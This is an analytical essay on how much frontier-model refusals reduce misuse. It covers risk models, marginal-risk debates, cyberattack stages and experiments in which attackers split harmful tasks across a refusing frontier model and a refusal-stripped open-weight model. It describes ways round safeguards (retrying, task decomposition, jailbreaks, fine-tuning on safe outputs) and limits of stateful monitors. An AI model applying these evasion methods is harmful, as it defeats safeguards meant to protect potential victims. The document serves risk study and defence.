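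Attackers can also get past refusals by retrying. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of recognising a disguised request each time it is reworded, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten versions has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Monitoring and account bans help because they limit how often the attacker can try, which a trained refusal alone does not do.

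### Where the simple model breaks down

Multiplying the chances is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. People often estimate the steps separately, and the product can then be badly wrong. Anterola and colleagues ran into this problem when they multiplied estimates for the phases of an attack on a company network and got a chance of 8.4 per cent. In AISI's simulation, Mythos Preview completed a similar attack in six runs out of ten. Anterola and colleagues leave the sevenfold gap as an open question. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the phase estimates came from a ransomware scenario and the simulation gives every model a fixed way into the network. But leaving out the entry phase raises the product only to 14 per cent.

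Correlation between steps, which their formula neglects, may explain some of the rest. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of five steps 90 per cent of the time, while the other half succeed 30 per cent of the time. The average success rate per step is 60 per cent, and raising that to the fifth power suggests that 8 per cent of attackers would complete all five steps. But 30 per cent would, and nearly all of them would be skilled.

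The average also doesn't show which attackers a refusal would stop. Most unskilled attackers would have failed anyway, and skilled ones may need little help. A refusal makes the most difference to people in between, who can manage everything except the hard step. It is probably harder to estimate how many such people there are than to measure what a model can do.

Refusals can also be more effective than multiplying the steps' success probabilities would suggest, because one step can affect another. If a weak model does clumsy work early in an attack, it may alert the defenders and cause a later step to fail that would otherwise have been easy.

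The result also depends on how finely the modeller divides the project. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of success, a project with ten steps has a 35 per cent chance overall, and one with twenty steps has a 12 per cent chance. Murray and colleagues therefore include only steps essential to the attack and avoid counting the same cause of failure twice. They also warn that a very detailed model will miss some routes a real attacker might find.

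There may also be a step that no AI can do, such as getting hold of a controlled material. If the example had a sixth step with a 0.1 chance of success whichever model the attacker used, the project's chance would fall to 6 per cent with an unrestricted frontier model and to 1 per cent with the original open-weight model. Refusing everything would still divide the attacker's chance by about five, but it would prevent 5 successes in 100 attempts rather than 50. If the sixth step were impossible, refusing would prevent none. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) raise this possibility for biological weapons in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, saying that access to information may not be a major barrier. Preventing 5 attacks in 100 could still be very valuable if each one would kill many people.

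The pipeline formula covers only the chance that an attempt succeeds. Total risk also depends on how often people try and how much harm a success does. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack and estimates AI's effect on the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. All four contributed to the added risk, and none was consistently the largest factor. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

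A refusal that skilled attackers can easily get round may still reduce the number of attempts. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight releases, safeguards that users can remove may still deter opportunists, but they are worthwhile only if the deterrence outweighs the drawbacks, including the extra trouble for defenders.

### Marginal risk and its critics

The gap between what an attacker can do with the frontier model and with the best substitute is a marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a framework for assessing marginal risk in February 2024. They were interested in the reverse comparison, namely whether open models add risk beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. But their six steps work equally well for a frontier model compared with open ones:

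1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Establish how much risk already exists without the model.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds risk beyond this.
5. Consider how easily defenders could deal with the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They said these studies could not show an increase in risk on their own, but did not say the studies were wrong. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what was already available.

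Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk from open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. For fake sexual images of real people, they judged it considerable, because open models let non-experts make such images easily and defending against them was hard. The cyber judgement dates from before open-weight models could build advanced exploits. Kapoor and colleagues also assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, and that assumption now needs fresh evidence.

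Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits. Even a careful estimate of marginal risk is not enough to determine whether a refusal's benefits outweigh the harm to legitimate users.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the answer. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. It finds that developers do not consistently specify which one they use.

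In an illustrative calculation, Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime, compared with a world without AI. For a model that cannot complete AISI's simulated attack, the estimate is $49.9 billion, nearly all of it from phishing, scams and other attacks by less skilled criminals. If such a model is already freely available, the stronger one would add only $18 billion a year. The inputs are rough assumptions, so the dollar figures deserve little weight.

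Critics of marginal risk object that many small margins can add up. In the worked example, suppose ten successive open-weight models each raise the chance of success at the fifth step by 0.05, taking it from 0.2 to 0.7. Each release adds only about 3 percentage points to the attacker's chance of completing the project, which may look acceptable, but together the ten releases raise that chance from 12 to 41 per cent. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with other available models can be useful, but warns that risk could grow exponentially if developers keep using existing models as the baseline.

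A similar problem arises when several developers take the same risk. In a LessWrong discussion of the post *marginal risk is bs*, one participant reasons that with three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. Another disagrees, giving an example of three developers with independent chances of 80 per cent each. If these are chances of causing a disaster, the total risk is 99.2 per cent and falls only to 96 per cent if one developer stops. Each developer can truthfully say that stopping alone would remove only about 3 points, even though the whole risk would disappear if all three stopped.

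*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says marginal risk is usually the better measure where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, provided the increase is measured in absolute terms. A 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same percentage rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill far more people. But the paper warns that if companies include the risk they expect from competitors' models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

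The objection is a persuasive warning about how much total risk to accept, but it does not show that marginal risk is the wrong measure of what a refusal achieves. When the open-weight model has a 0.7 chance at the hard step, the frontier developer's refusals lower the attacker's chance of success by 21 percentage points, not 50. It would be a mistake to treat the remaining 41 per cent as acceptable because other companies' models account for it. Analysts can keep that total in view by using a baseline without AI, and can measure how much the refusals reduce it by using one that includes today's open-weight models.

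## Can a refusing model still supply the hard parts?

A model that refuses every request it recognises as harmful can still help with the hard parts of a harmful project if they look like ordinary technical questions. The attacker can leave the openly malicious parts to an open-weight model with its refusals removed. Experiments on models released between 2023 and 2026 show that combining models this way works, but very unevenly. In the most thorough recent test, the attacker gained anywhere from none to more than three-quarters of the tasks that the frontier model was withholding, depending largely on which open-weight model was used.

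This is a problem for both sides of the dispute. A model that refuses most requests may still provide the help that matters, as in the earlier five-step example, where help with the hard step alone gave the attacker a 47 per cent chance of success. But if attackers do much better with both models than with the open-weight model alone, they need the frontier model more than people who call refusals symbolic assume.

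David Glukhov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter can reliably block a model's outputs by their meaning, because a model that follows instructions well can also be told to disguise what it writes. The problem is undecidable in general, so no procedure gives the right answer in every case. They also describe "mosaic prompting", in which a user combines permissible answers into an impermissible whole. They conclude that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem and not expect better filters alone to solve it. However, a filter that is sometimes wrong may still stop most attempts, and only experiments can show how many it stops.

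### The 2024 experiment

Later work builds on a study by Jones and colleagues. In their formal threat model, the attacker has a set of models and a goal, defined as a test that any output either passes or fails. At each turn, the attacker looks at everything the models have produced so far, chooses a model and writes it a prompt. The attacker wins if an output passes the test within a fixed number of turns, and can win without any model breaking its own rules. Jones and colleagues add that the attacker must be limited in some way, since a person who could produce the harmful output unaided would gain nothing from the models. In their experiments, the attacker is limited to an automated strategy fixed in advance and cannot step in to repair the results.

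The main experiment used 100 programming problems, each paired with three security flaws, for a total of 300 examples. The goal was a program that worked but contained the chosen flaw, such as a saboteur might slip into shared software. The frontier model, one of Anthropic's Claude 3 models, did the ordinary programming, and a weaker open-weight model did the malicious part. GPT-4 then judged whether each program worked and whether it contained the flaw.

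Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, succeeded 2 per cent of the time in a single attempt and 3 per cent when the task was split and it did both parts itself. Claude 3 Opus scored zero either way because it nearly always refused. Together they succeeded 43 per cent of the time. Since splitting the task helped neither model much on its own, the gain must have come from combining the two.

Other pairs did less well:

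| Open-weight model | Alone, single attempt | With Claude 3 Haiku | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 11% | 10% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2% | 39% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 42% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 24% | 31% |

Llama 2 13B reached only 4 per cent with the best Claude model, so a strong partner cannot make up for a model that fails at its own share of the work. Mixtral rose only from 25 to 31 per cent, and with 300 examples a difference that small could be chance. Mistral 7B started at almost the same level as Mixtral and doubled its score. Claude probably solved most of the programming problems, in which case the combined score mainly measures how well the open-weight model did the malicious part. The weak model therefore has to be good enough to use the help, and neither its size nor its score when working alone reliably indicates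 whether it is.

The table also shows that Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, raised Llama 2 70B to 39 per cent, nearly as high as Opus did. The parts of these tasks that were hard for Llama 2 therefore did not need the strongest model available. The experiment shows that useful help can get past refusals, but not that only a frontier model could have given it. A later open-weight model might have done the programming just as well.

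In a second experiment with 130 hacking scripts, the open-weight model itself generated the prompts for the frontier model. Mixtral's success rate rose from 11 per cent alone to 22 per cent with Opus, while Mistral 7B's rose only from 2 to 5 per cent.

The evidence is limited because Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming problems, GPT-4 marked the answers, and all the models are at least two and a half years old. Jones and colleagues accept that security professionals would have been better judges, but there were 12,000 outputs, and some of the researchers themselves struggled to tell whether a program was correct without a model's help. They argue that a jump from 3 to 43 per cent is too large for marking errors to explain. That is reasonable for the Llama 2 70B result, but less so for the small differences elsewhere in the table.

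### Questions that frontier models refuse

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) make a more basic criticism in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They found that later models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, did not refuse the example tasks that Jones and colleagues had published. An attacker has no reason to split up a task that the frontier model will do when asked. Other test sets have the same weakness. For example, two Claude models answered more than 99.9 per cent of the questions in a leading set on dangerous knowledge.

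Brown and colleagues created Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a method for producing questions that frontier models refuse and weaker open-weight models get wrong. They had GPT-4.1 generate 4,800 candidates. They kept the 4,042 whose answers several strong models agreed on, then the 1,227 of those that safety-trained Claude models refused, and finally the ones that two open-weight models nearly always got wrong. Only 50 biology questions remained, along with some on cybersecurity. Most of the refused questions were removed in the last step because the open-weight models answered them correctly too often. This somewhat supports the view that refusals are symbolic, at least for questions that test knowledge.

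On the remaining 50 biology questions, refusals withheld correct answers that splitting the questions partly recovered. GPT-5 answered 1 per cent correctly when asked directly. The score rose to 51 per cent when a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, broke each question into harmless-looking ones and combined GPT-5's answers. The best conventional jailbreak, a prompt designed to stop a model from refusing, reached 19 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 3 to 46 per cent with splitting, about the same as with the best jailbreak.

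The attacker gains less than these jumps suggest. The questions were multiple choice and Qwen's score was close to chance, so an attacker without GPT-5 would still have got some of them right. The "correct" answers were also only the ones that several models agreed on, and choosing the right option is very different from doing laboratory work.

Refusals still had some effect on the split-up questions, as GPT-5 answered only about 48 per cent of the smaller requests. Splitting also lowered accuracy on questions that models were willing to answer directly, because some meaning is lost when a weak model takes a problem apart and puts it back together. An attacker who gets round a refusal this way may therefore get worse help than the frontier model could have given openly.

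### Newer models

*Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) is the closest replication on recent models. A small open-weight model with its refusals removed ran a whole hacking task and consulted a frontier model when it got stuck. The frontier model received only separate technical questions and had no memory of earlier ones. The researchers counted a task only if the frontier model could solve it but refused when asked outright, and the small model failed it three times with the same supporting software but without consulting the frontier model.

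The experiment used two sets of 43 tasks. CyBench consists of puzzles from security competitions. BountyBench requires a working attack on a known flaw in a real software project. The table shows how many withheld tasks each small model recovered by consulting GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8.

| Open-weight model | CyBench, GPT-5.5 | CyBench, Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
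| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

As in 2024, the choice of open-weight partner mattered a lot. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B each solved 14 BountyBench tasks without help, but only Gemma solved additional tasks by consulting GPT-5.5. On one task, Gemma succeeded after three consultations, while Muse consulted Opus 18, 21 and 27 times in three attempts and failed each time. Muse repeatedly prompted Opus to read files that only Muse could open. Refusals also remained partly effective against the best partner. GPT-5.5 could solve all 14 of Gemma-4-31B's CyBench tasks, but Gemma could not get enough help from it to finish six of them.

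The frontier models refused in this experiment because the researchers gave them an extra, stricter instruction. Without it, GPT-5.5 solved 32 of the 43 CyBench tasks when asked directly, so a real attacker with these tasks could simply have asked. The results therefore show how well splitting would work against a stricter policy than the one GPT-5.5 normally applied to such exercises.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gain. On its own, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of difficult CyBench tasks. It solved 37 to 40 per cent of them when it directed several copies of GPT-5.2, each of which saw only a small piece of the work.

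Refusal rates also fall sharply when a harmful task is split up and the same model does every piece. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, gave seven AI agents 253 harmful office and computing tasks, such as tampering with financial records. Six of the agents, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3, refused 88 to 96 per cent of the tasks when given them whole, but 6 to 17 per cent when given them in pieces, with their memory cleared between pieces. The share of full harmful tasks they completed rose from at most 3 per cent to between 43 and 68 per cent.

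Kothamasu and colleagues also gave the whole tasks to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with its refusals removed. It never refused but still completed none of them, so removing refusals alone was not enough. But that model is very weak by 2026 standards. An attacker could remove the refusals from GLM-5.3 and give it the whole tasks, which the researchers did not try. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed more of the split-up tasks than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, which is further reason to doubt that these tasks need a frontier model.

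None of these experiments measures what a frontier model adds for an attacker who already has the best open-weight model. Gemma-4-31B is far smaller than GLM-5.3. A stronger open-weight model would probably make better use of each answer, and Russinovich and colleagues suggest that the gains could therefore be larger, but it would also need help with fewer tasks. It is an open question which effect is bigger, and this matters a lot for judging how much a refusing frontier model still contributes. For now, the results apply best to attackers who can run only a fairly small model.

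Attackers can also train an open-weight model on a frontier model's harmless answers. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) did this and closed about 39 per cent of the gap between the open-weight model and a stronger closed model on a set of dangerous scientific tasks. Training on harmless answers had about a third less effect than training on harmful ones. If open-weight developers train on closed models' outputs on a large scale, as OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing in January 2025, some of a frontier model's ability may reach attackers who never use it.

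### Steps that reveal their purpose

Defenders of refusals can reply that some hard steps are difficult to disguise, and the biology part of the Microsoft study gives them some support. Russinovich and colleagues used a human expert's marking schemes to score written answers about eight steps of a hypothetical biological attack. Gemma-4-31B averaged 62 out of 100 on its own, 75 with the supporting software, and 83 when it could also consult GPT-5.5 or xAI's Grok-4.3. The software, which included information from the marking schemes, therefore improved the score more than the frontier models did.

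Consultation helped most with steps that overlap with ordinary research. It helped less with the later steps, whose purpose is more obvious, and added nothing on one of them. GPT-5.5's filters also tended to block more requests on the steps where consultation helped least. This pattern fits the theory that a refusal protects most when the hardest step is also the hardest to disguise. But the scores are weak evidence about real attacks, because the judge, Grok-4.3, was also one of the consultants, and a better-written plan may not lead to success in a laboratory.

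In cybersecurity, hard steps are often easier to disguise, because defenders ask many of the same technical questions as attackers. A developer could block whole subjects instead of just requests that look harmful. That would catch more of the disguised requests, but it would also turn away students, programmers and security staff. Russinovich and colleagues warn that blocking every small question that might contribute to misuse would substantially hinder legitimate work.

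### Judging requests together

Monitoring can help limit this kind of misuse while the model refuses fewer individual requests. If each request looks harmless, the evidence of misuse lies in the combination, so detecting it requires a "stateful" safeguard, one that tracks earlier requests. System-level safeguards around the model do this tracking.

Brown and colleagues tested the idea in 2025. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen harmful request as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard, a widely used filter, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on pieces of split-up questions. Training it on examples of the attacks raised its score on those pieces to 0.76.

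They then kept a list of up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a model judge the list as a whole. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the score rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. The trained version of Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the method seems to need a judge that can reason about how requests fit together. Every detector raised more false alarms when a user's harmful requests were a small part of a long and mostly innocent history.

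The 2026 study by Brown and colleagues extended this from single users to groups of accounts. Their monitor groups incoming conversations by similarity and, when a group looks suspicious enough, has a language model examine it for signs of a shared harmful aim. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it detected 66 per cent of the hidden attacks while wrongly refusing something in 1.5 per cent of harmless conversations. A monitor that examined each conversation separately detected 55 per cent at the same false-alarm rate. The group monitor also detected attacks up to about 30 per cent earlier, which matters when the most harmful steps come last.

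The improvement is real but modest. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, a false-alarm rate of 1.5 per cent would cause about 15,000 wrongful refusals a day. Real attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, and the monitor's advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew. Brown and colleagues say that their method helps to catch split-up attacks but does not solve the problem. Developers can also investigate more slowly afterwards, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it uncovered a hacking campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

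Any monitor of this kind must know which requests belong together. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove that when a service cannot link an attacker's identities and the attacker can keep retrying, no monitor working from the requests alone can reliably stop split-up attacks without also blocking many harmless users. A developer who wants to prevent more of these attacks therefore has to make identities harder to obtain or easier to link. Trusted access programmes already do this for developers' most capable models by verifying users' identities, but unverified people can still use the public versions of frontier models.

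## Which steps of a cyberattack still need the strongest model?

Probably no step of an attack on an ordinary, poorly defended target still needs the strongest model. By late 2026, open-weight models can look for targets, find many software flaws and build working exploits for some of them. Closed models are still clearly better at breaking the best-protected software and at carrying a long attack through a network unaided, so a frontier model's refusal can still hinder an attacker at those steps.

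| Stage | Poorly defended target | Well-defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Open-weight models suffice | Open-weight models suffice |
| Finding a flaw | Open-weight models suffice | They often suffice, with good supporting software |
| Building a working exploit | Open-weight models suffice | They have succeeded against Firefox and failed against Chrome |
| Moving through the network | They sometimes succeed unaided | Closed models are well ahead |
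| Cashing in | Probably depends little on the model | Probably depends little on the model |

### Finding targets

Criminals who don't care whom they attack can search the internet for machines with a known weakness, and ordinary scanning programs did this long before AI. FortiBleed, a large hacking campaign against Fortinet's network devices, began in February 2026 with mass scanning and automated password guessing, according to Uren's newsletter.

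Open-weight models can also do the harder version of this work, which is finding out what a particular network contains and where it looks weak. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 often completed this reconnaissance in simulated attacks, though it never completed an entire attack. This is one of the easy steps in the earlier five-step example, and a frontier model's refusal to help with it changes little.

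### Finding a flaw

Many attackers don't need to discover a new flaw. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues point out in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (2026) that a large share of real-world harm comes from publicly known flaws on machines whose owners haven't installed the fix. An attacker needs a new flaw mainly when the target updates promptly.

The argument over whether finding new flaws takes a frontier model began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of them in major operating systems and browsers. Within two days, Fort replied in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could do much of the same analysis. His company, AISLE, which uses AI to find and fix software flaws, took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, cut out the relevant code and showed it to eight models, most of them open-weight. All eight spotted a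 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest model uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

The models' results differed sharply on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. Only OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b worked out the full chain of reasoning. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, rated the OpenBSD code as robust. Fort concludes that ability in this field is "jagged", meaning that no model is best at every task, and that the system around a model matters more than the model.

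A reader then asked whether the models could distinguish the repaired FreeBSD code from the flawed original. AISLE gave six of them both versions, three times each. All six found the flaw in the original every time, but only GPT-OSS-120b consistently labelled the repaired code safe. Three of the others reported a flaw in the repaired code every time. This weakens the first result considerably, because a model that flags all code as vulnerable would also have flagged the original every time.

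The more basic objection is that AISLE had already done the hard part by choosing which code to show the models. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested this on the same two flaws. Semgrep gave three leading closed models and two models it classed as open-source eight attempts at each flaw, first with the whole file and then with only the function that contained the flaw. No model fully identified either flaw from the whole file, but they came much closer with the single function. On the FreeBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 then named the right function first and gave part of the mechanism in all eight attempts, whereas with the whole file it had mentioned that function only as an afterthought. Qwen 3.6-plus gave six such answers with the single function, after only one passing mention with the whole file.

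In Semgrep's test, showing a model the right function therefore helped more than switching from an open model to a closed one. But Semgrep used a single plain prompt, whereas Anthropic had run Mythos Preview inside software that let it rank files, test its guesses and try again. The test shows that the search is hard for a model without such software, but leaves open whether models other than Mythos Preview could do it with that support.

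AISLE responded by automating the search. Its *System Over Model* describes nano-analyzer, a simple program that scans whole codebases without anyone telling the model where to look. The program repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw, even with a model that uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time. It also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed, which are better evidence because AISLE already knew about the first flaw. These bugs suggest that software can do at least some of the work of directing a model to the right code, which Semgrep considered the hard part.

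Schneier (2026) made a broader claim in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, writing that a smaller, cheaper model was "also just as good", though it needed more scaffolding (guidance and supporting software from the user). *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people cited AISLE's first study as evidence for far more than it had shown. The post compares the study to asking models how a lockpick might work without having them make one and try it.

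Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and concludes that it is unclear how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with the same funding.

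The case of curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, fits this explanation. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI infers that those tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview could have found. The code still had flaws, as Fort's later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, reports that curl has since confirmed 12 more vulnerabilities. He also credits AISLE with finding more than 200 publicly catalogued flaws with "widely available or open-source-derived models". That description could include closed models on general sale, so the total doesn't show what open-weight models can do alone.

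AISLE promotes the idea that the system matters most, Anthropic sells the model and Semgrep sells code scanning, and each company's results favour its own business. Still, most of the evidence is consistent with open-weight models being able to find many new flaws when run inside a decent search program. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview stood out by raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious. It could often check a suspected flaw by building an exploit for it, so part of its advantage in finding flaws came from its skill at exploit building, the next stage of an attack.

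### Building a working exploit

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic say that, in attacks on recently fixed flaws, scarce expertise has historically limited exploit building more than any other step. They gave security fixes for Firefox and Windows to Anthropic's models with the models' safeguards off. For each fix, the models first had to crash the program using the flaw it repaired, then turn that flaw into a working exploit.

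| Task | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Crash Firefox's JavaScript engine (18 fixes) | 11 | 14 |
| Build a working exploit for it | 2 | 8 |
| Crash Windows (21 fixes) | 15 | 18 |
| Take full control of Windows | 0 | 8 |

The two models were fairly close in their ability to cause a crash, but the restricted model often managed to exploit one, while the best model sold to the public usually failed. Exploitation therefore looked like a real bottleneck in June 2026. The eight Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each.

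AISLE's first study had suggested the same boundary. The small models it tested reasoned well about whether the FreeBSD flaw was exploitable, but when AISLE described a practical obstacle that Mythos Preview had overcome, none proposed the same solution. Several suggested plausible-looking alternatives, but nobody tested them. Fort accepts that this kind of creative engineering may be where a model like Mythos Preview differs from smaller ones.

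The open-weight model GLM-5.3 closed much of this gap in August, nearly matching Mythos Preview in Fasano and colleagues' trials, which used a test environment. In October, Epoch AI published an experiment on whether GLM-5.3 could break software that millions of people use.

### Epoch AI's Firefox and Chrome experiment

The experiment exploited the patch gap, the time between a developer publishing the code of a security fix and users receiving the update. Anyone can read Firefox's code, so an attacker can study a new fix, work out what was wrong and attack people who don't have the update yet. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) asked GLM-5.3 to do this for six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, the model had up to 48 hours and only the information that was public on the release date.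 It had to build a web page that would send a file from a visitor's computer to the attacker, with the visitor doing nothing but loading the page.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions, and each cost about $1,000 in computing. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. A real attacker could use the same method to steal saved passwords, or the small files that keep people logged in to websites. The researchers told the model the task was a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other provider they used refused or blocked the work.

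Every successful attack on the most recent versions of Firefox combined a flaw from a published fix with a second flaw that nobody had made public. In one attempt, the model found an upcoming fix for a memory flaw and used the flaw to read and change the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections still kept it away from the file. It then diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that failed and added further stages until the attack worked. Ament and colleagues reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it in the version released on 27 October.

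A similar effort against Google Chrome failed after the researchers spent around $100,000 on computing. They caution that this is only weak evidence of Chrome's safety, since better prompts or a stronger open-weight model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, might succeed.

The $1,000 figure leaves out most of the cost. Epoch AI spent a total of more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, which is more than $16,000 for each of the six versions. Ament and colleagues designed the setup to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but such a person would struggle to pay for that research or to know what to build. A group that planned to attack every new version could spread the cost much further, and anyone who obtained a finished setup could avoid most of it. So an attacker no longer needs rare skill at building exploits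 by hand, but does need money and some engineering ability, and a frontier model's refusal has little effect on either.

The second flaw was probably the scarcer of the two. Firefox now ships updates every week, so attackers regularly get new fixes to study, but the attacks on recent versions also depended on a flaw that Mozilla could remove once it knew about it. As in the pipeline formula, both parts had to work, so Mozilla could break the attack by fixing either one. Ament and colleagues expect the October fix to make further attacks of this kind harder. An attacker would now have to find another hidden flaw, and open-weight models are already fairly good at finding flaws.

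The Chrome result suggests that which step is hardest depends on the target. GLM-5.3 had run code of its choosing in some ExploitBench tasks, which use Chrome's JavaScript engine. But according to Epoch AI, even a top score on the benchmark means running code inside the browser's sandbox, which limits what a web page can reach. An attacker who wants a visitor's files still has to escape the sandbox, which may partly explain why success on the benchmark did not carry over to the browser. Anthropic's April announcement, as Fort summarises it, included attacks in which Mythos Preview chained four browser flaws to escape a sandbox. If so, a closed model could do this sort of work about six months before an open-weight model failed to break Chrome, and refusing to help with this step denies attackers a valuable capability.

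Closed-source software may also remain difficult for open-weight models to attack. Mythos Preview's eight Windows exploits show that a frontier model can work from the compiled program, without its source code. Ament and colleagues have not tried this with open-weight models, though they expect the threat to grow.

### Moving through a network

An exploit usually gives an attacker access to one machine. Reaching anything valuable may take dozens more steps, and open-weight models are furthest behind frontier models at this stage.

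Open-weight models are improving quickly on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multistage scenarios. GLM-5.2 completed none of them. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* records the first completion by an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 then completed three of 13 scenarios at least once. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 used one compromised application to reach internal services, found other routes through the network and coordinated work on several machines. Irregular tested the model as Z.ai released it, without modifying it to remove refusals, and it refused nothing.

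Closed models remain well ahead. AsiaOne reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical assessment. In the middle of the year, even the strongest models were unreliable at completing such scenarios. Mythos 5 finished 37 per cent of its runs on Irregular's scenarios, Mythos Preview 29 per cent and Opus 4.8 17 per cent, according to figures that Epoch AI collected.

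GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 stalled on average at about steps 11 and 17 of the UK AISI's 32-step attack, and AISI left open whether such stalls come from a lack of skill or a lack of endurance. Refusals matter more if the models lack skill, because one good answer from a frontier model could get the attacker past the obstacle. If they lack endurance, an expert could compensate without a frontier model by keeping track of the plan and giving the open-weight model one job at a time.

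Irregular thinks endurance is the main problem. It found that GLM-5.2 matched the technical depth of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 on short tasks but did worse than both on the long scenarios. Kimi K3's results on the UK network also point this way, because they look more like unreliability than a missing skill. It completed one of its ten runs, which shows that it had the skill for every step on at least one route, and the other nine must have stopped at about step 15 on average.

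If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent of one another, a model that finished one run in ten would succeed at about 93 per cent of steps, and one that finished seven in ten would succeed at about 99 per cent. Real steps vary in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how an open-weight model could nearly match a closed one on separate tasks and still fail most long attacks. A clearer way to test whether a particular step is the obstacle would be to start a model just after the step where it usually stops and see whether it continues easily.

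The simulation is also easier than many real networks in some respects. UK AISI and CAISI note that it has no active defenders or defensive software, that models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, and that the designers built in a route that works. An open-weight model that makes more mistakes would presumably do worse against a defender who notices them, and the simulation would then understate the advantage of closed models against a well-defended company.

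### Cashing in

To make money, a criminal has to sell stolen data, demand a ransom or use access to the victim's systems for fraud. Open-weight models can write a threatening letter or sort through stolen files. Nobody appears to have published a test showing that a frontier model makes this stage much more likely to succeed.

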